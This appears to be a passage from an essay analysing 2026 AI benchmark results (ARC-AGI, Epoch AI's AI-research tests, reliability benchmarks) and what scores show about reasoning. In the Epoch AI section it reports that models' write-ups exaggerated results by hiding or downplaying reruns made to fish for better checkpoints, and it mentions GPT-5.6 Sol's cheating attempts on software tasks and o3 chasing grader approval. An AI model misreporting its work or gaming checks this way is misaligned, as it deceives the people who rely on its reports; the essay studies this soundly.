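*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contest's winning score on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation (adjusting a system to the test puzzles while it solves them). Memorised answers can't explain the result, because the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, ran his system offline on hidden puzzles (Faisal, 2026; EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). But contestants could design their systems for grid puzzles, so the score is weak evidence of how well those systems would do on other tasks.

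The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games. Players receive no rules or stated goal and must discover both by acting. People can solve all the games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%.

Part of the problem was the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with a harness that kept its reasoning between moves and condensed old history. These changes raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%*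 (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores with two harnesses. The standard harness carried forward only the notes the model wrote, while the other, called a provider adapter, preserved its reasoning. The table shows percentage scores by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

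| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes the 99.9% to the harness. The harness does account for the 37-point difference between the best scores in the two columns. But it gave the model memory, not knowledge of the games, and a person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would also do worse. Preserving the reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to only 38.3% in OpenAI's test, so most of the difference between that score and Astra's probably comes from the model. Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% with the provider adapter, and the best offline system in the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%,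 according to Faisal.

ARC Prize's description of how Astra played also counts against the statistical view. The model wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a compact notation for tracking the state and planning moves. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so that models can't memorise them. Even so, a rise from below 1% to 62.7% in about half a year could reflect better general reasoning, training on many similar games, or both. A new test in a very different format would help separate these explanations. ARC-AGI-4 would be one if it tests open-ended innovation, as Case and Danger say it does.

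### Where open-ended work lags

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws the same distinction within AI research, where agents make progress when success is easy to verify. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions in July 2026. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

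The research group Epoch AI measured one such gap. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each had a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of processor time, but no internet access.

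Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared results after similar amounts of time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups exaggerated the results. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could look better by chance. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's mean score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own reruns.

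This test covers one innovation, so it can't give a general success rate. Epoch AI also tested models on a wider range of work, using 11 of its own tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A report that meets most criteria may still contain a mistake that makes it useless, so this average doesn't mean that 65% of the work was ready to use.

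A model can speed up a research team considerably even if it can't finish a project alone, because the people on the team choose the questions and catch the mistakes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase.

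### Whether correlational features explain the gap

The misleading write-ups may reflect reliance on a high measured score, a correlational feature much like the grader's approval in Højmark and colleagues' study of o3. The problem also affects tasks with automatic checks. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on software tasks depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating attempts.

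Models also fell short when they knew the method, which reliance on a cue doesn't explain. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 appeared to have memorised details of the SDPO paper. Astra partly reimplemented the method and got the highest score in the test, while Fable 5.1 gave up on implementing it after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. Owen and Bye infer that implementing ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

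The earlier calculation with 20 steps suggests why. A research project contains many decisions that no program can check, and a mistake in a training experiment may take hours to show up. Developers can't easily use reinforcement learning with checkable rewards for such decisions, so models probably get less practice at them. Real work can also require models to gather context and use tools, as Epoch AI's tasks did, whereas most benchmark questions contain everything the model needs.

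Some of the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work comes from the benchmarks themselves. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark. This can teach a model the benchmark's cues. They also point out that benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and set the difficulty by what earlier models could do instead of by what a job requires. Even a model that used no cues would score higher on such tests than on real work.

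### Reliability on easy questions

A model can also have high average accuracy and still be unreliable. If it answers each question correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance of 100 correct answers in a row is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For a 99% chance of getting all 100 right, it would need an accuracy of about 99.99% per question.

Google DeepMind published a benchmark for this kind of reliability on 24 November 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 easy prompts in groups of four closely related ones. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. They tested 18 models several times on each prompt. The top five answered 96% to 98% of individual attempts correctly, but were consistently right, across repeated attempts and related prompts, on 80.5% to 92.4% of the groups. Rojas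 (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first.

Much of this drop would occur even if mistakes were random. A model with 98% accuracy would then get four answers in a row right 92% of the time, and one with 96% accuracy would do so 85% of the time. The lower scores therefore don't show that small changes to a prompt confused the models. In every group, the top five also succeeded at least once in four attempts, so no group was entirely beyond them.

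Models also fail more often on this exam than they would on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Two of those models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If models from one company share weaknesses, this mix of models may have made the exam slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's newer models than for OpenAI's.

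Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. A model that misreads a colour will give a wrong answer however well it reasons afterwards. Cues may contribute to some of these errors, for example if a model reports an object's usual colour, but we can't tell from the total number of errors how often that happens.

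Repeating a question can help distinguish random slips from mistakes caused by a misleading cue. Suppose a model with 99% accuracy answers each question three times and we take the majority answer. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of the three answers are wrong is about 0.03%, and the chance of getting 100 questions in a row right rises from 37% to 97%. If a cue causes the mistakes, the model will tend to repeat them, so taking the majority answer will help little.

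### What a new headline score supports

If a model scores 95% on a new reasoning benchmark, and the questions and grading are sound, we can expect it to get about 95% of further questions from the same source right with the same harness and reasoning effort. Not all benchmarks are sound, however. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI recently reviewed eight and could verify only one. It found three flawed, and there was too little published information to judge the other four.

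The score is much weaker evidence that the model reasons, because a cue-follower might also score 95%. In that case, a thousand more questions from the same source would not help. Ten yes-or-no questions on which the cue gives no information could help a great deal. A cue-follower would have to guess on these, while a rule-follower would still be right 95% of the time. If the model gets nine of the ten right, the result favours the rule-follower by a factor of

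(0.95⁹ × 0.05)/0.5¹⁰ ≈ 32

If it gets only five right, the result favours the cue-follower by a factor of about 4,000. If nobody has identified the cue, researchers need new questions that the developer hasn't seen. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a trial of cryptographically secure environments for evaluating proprietary models, which might make it practical to keep the questions secret.

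Even a perfect score on questions with known answers should only modestly change our expectations for open-ended work. We would get stronger evidence by giving a model many unpublished research questions and having experts judge its results alongside human ones, without knowing which were which. If the experts accepted both equally often, and other researchers could reproduce the model's results, the gap between verifiable and open-ended research would have largely closed for questions of that kind.
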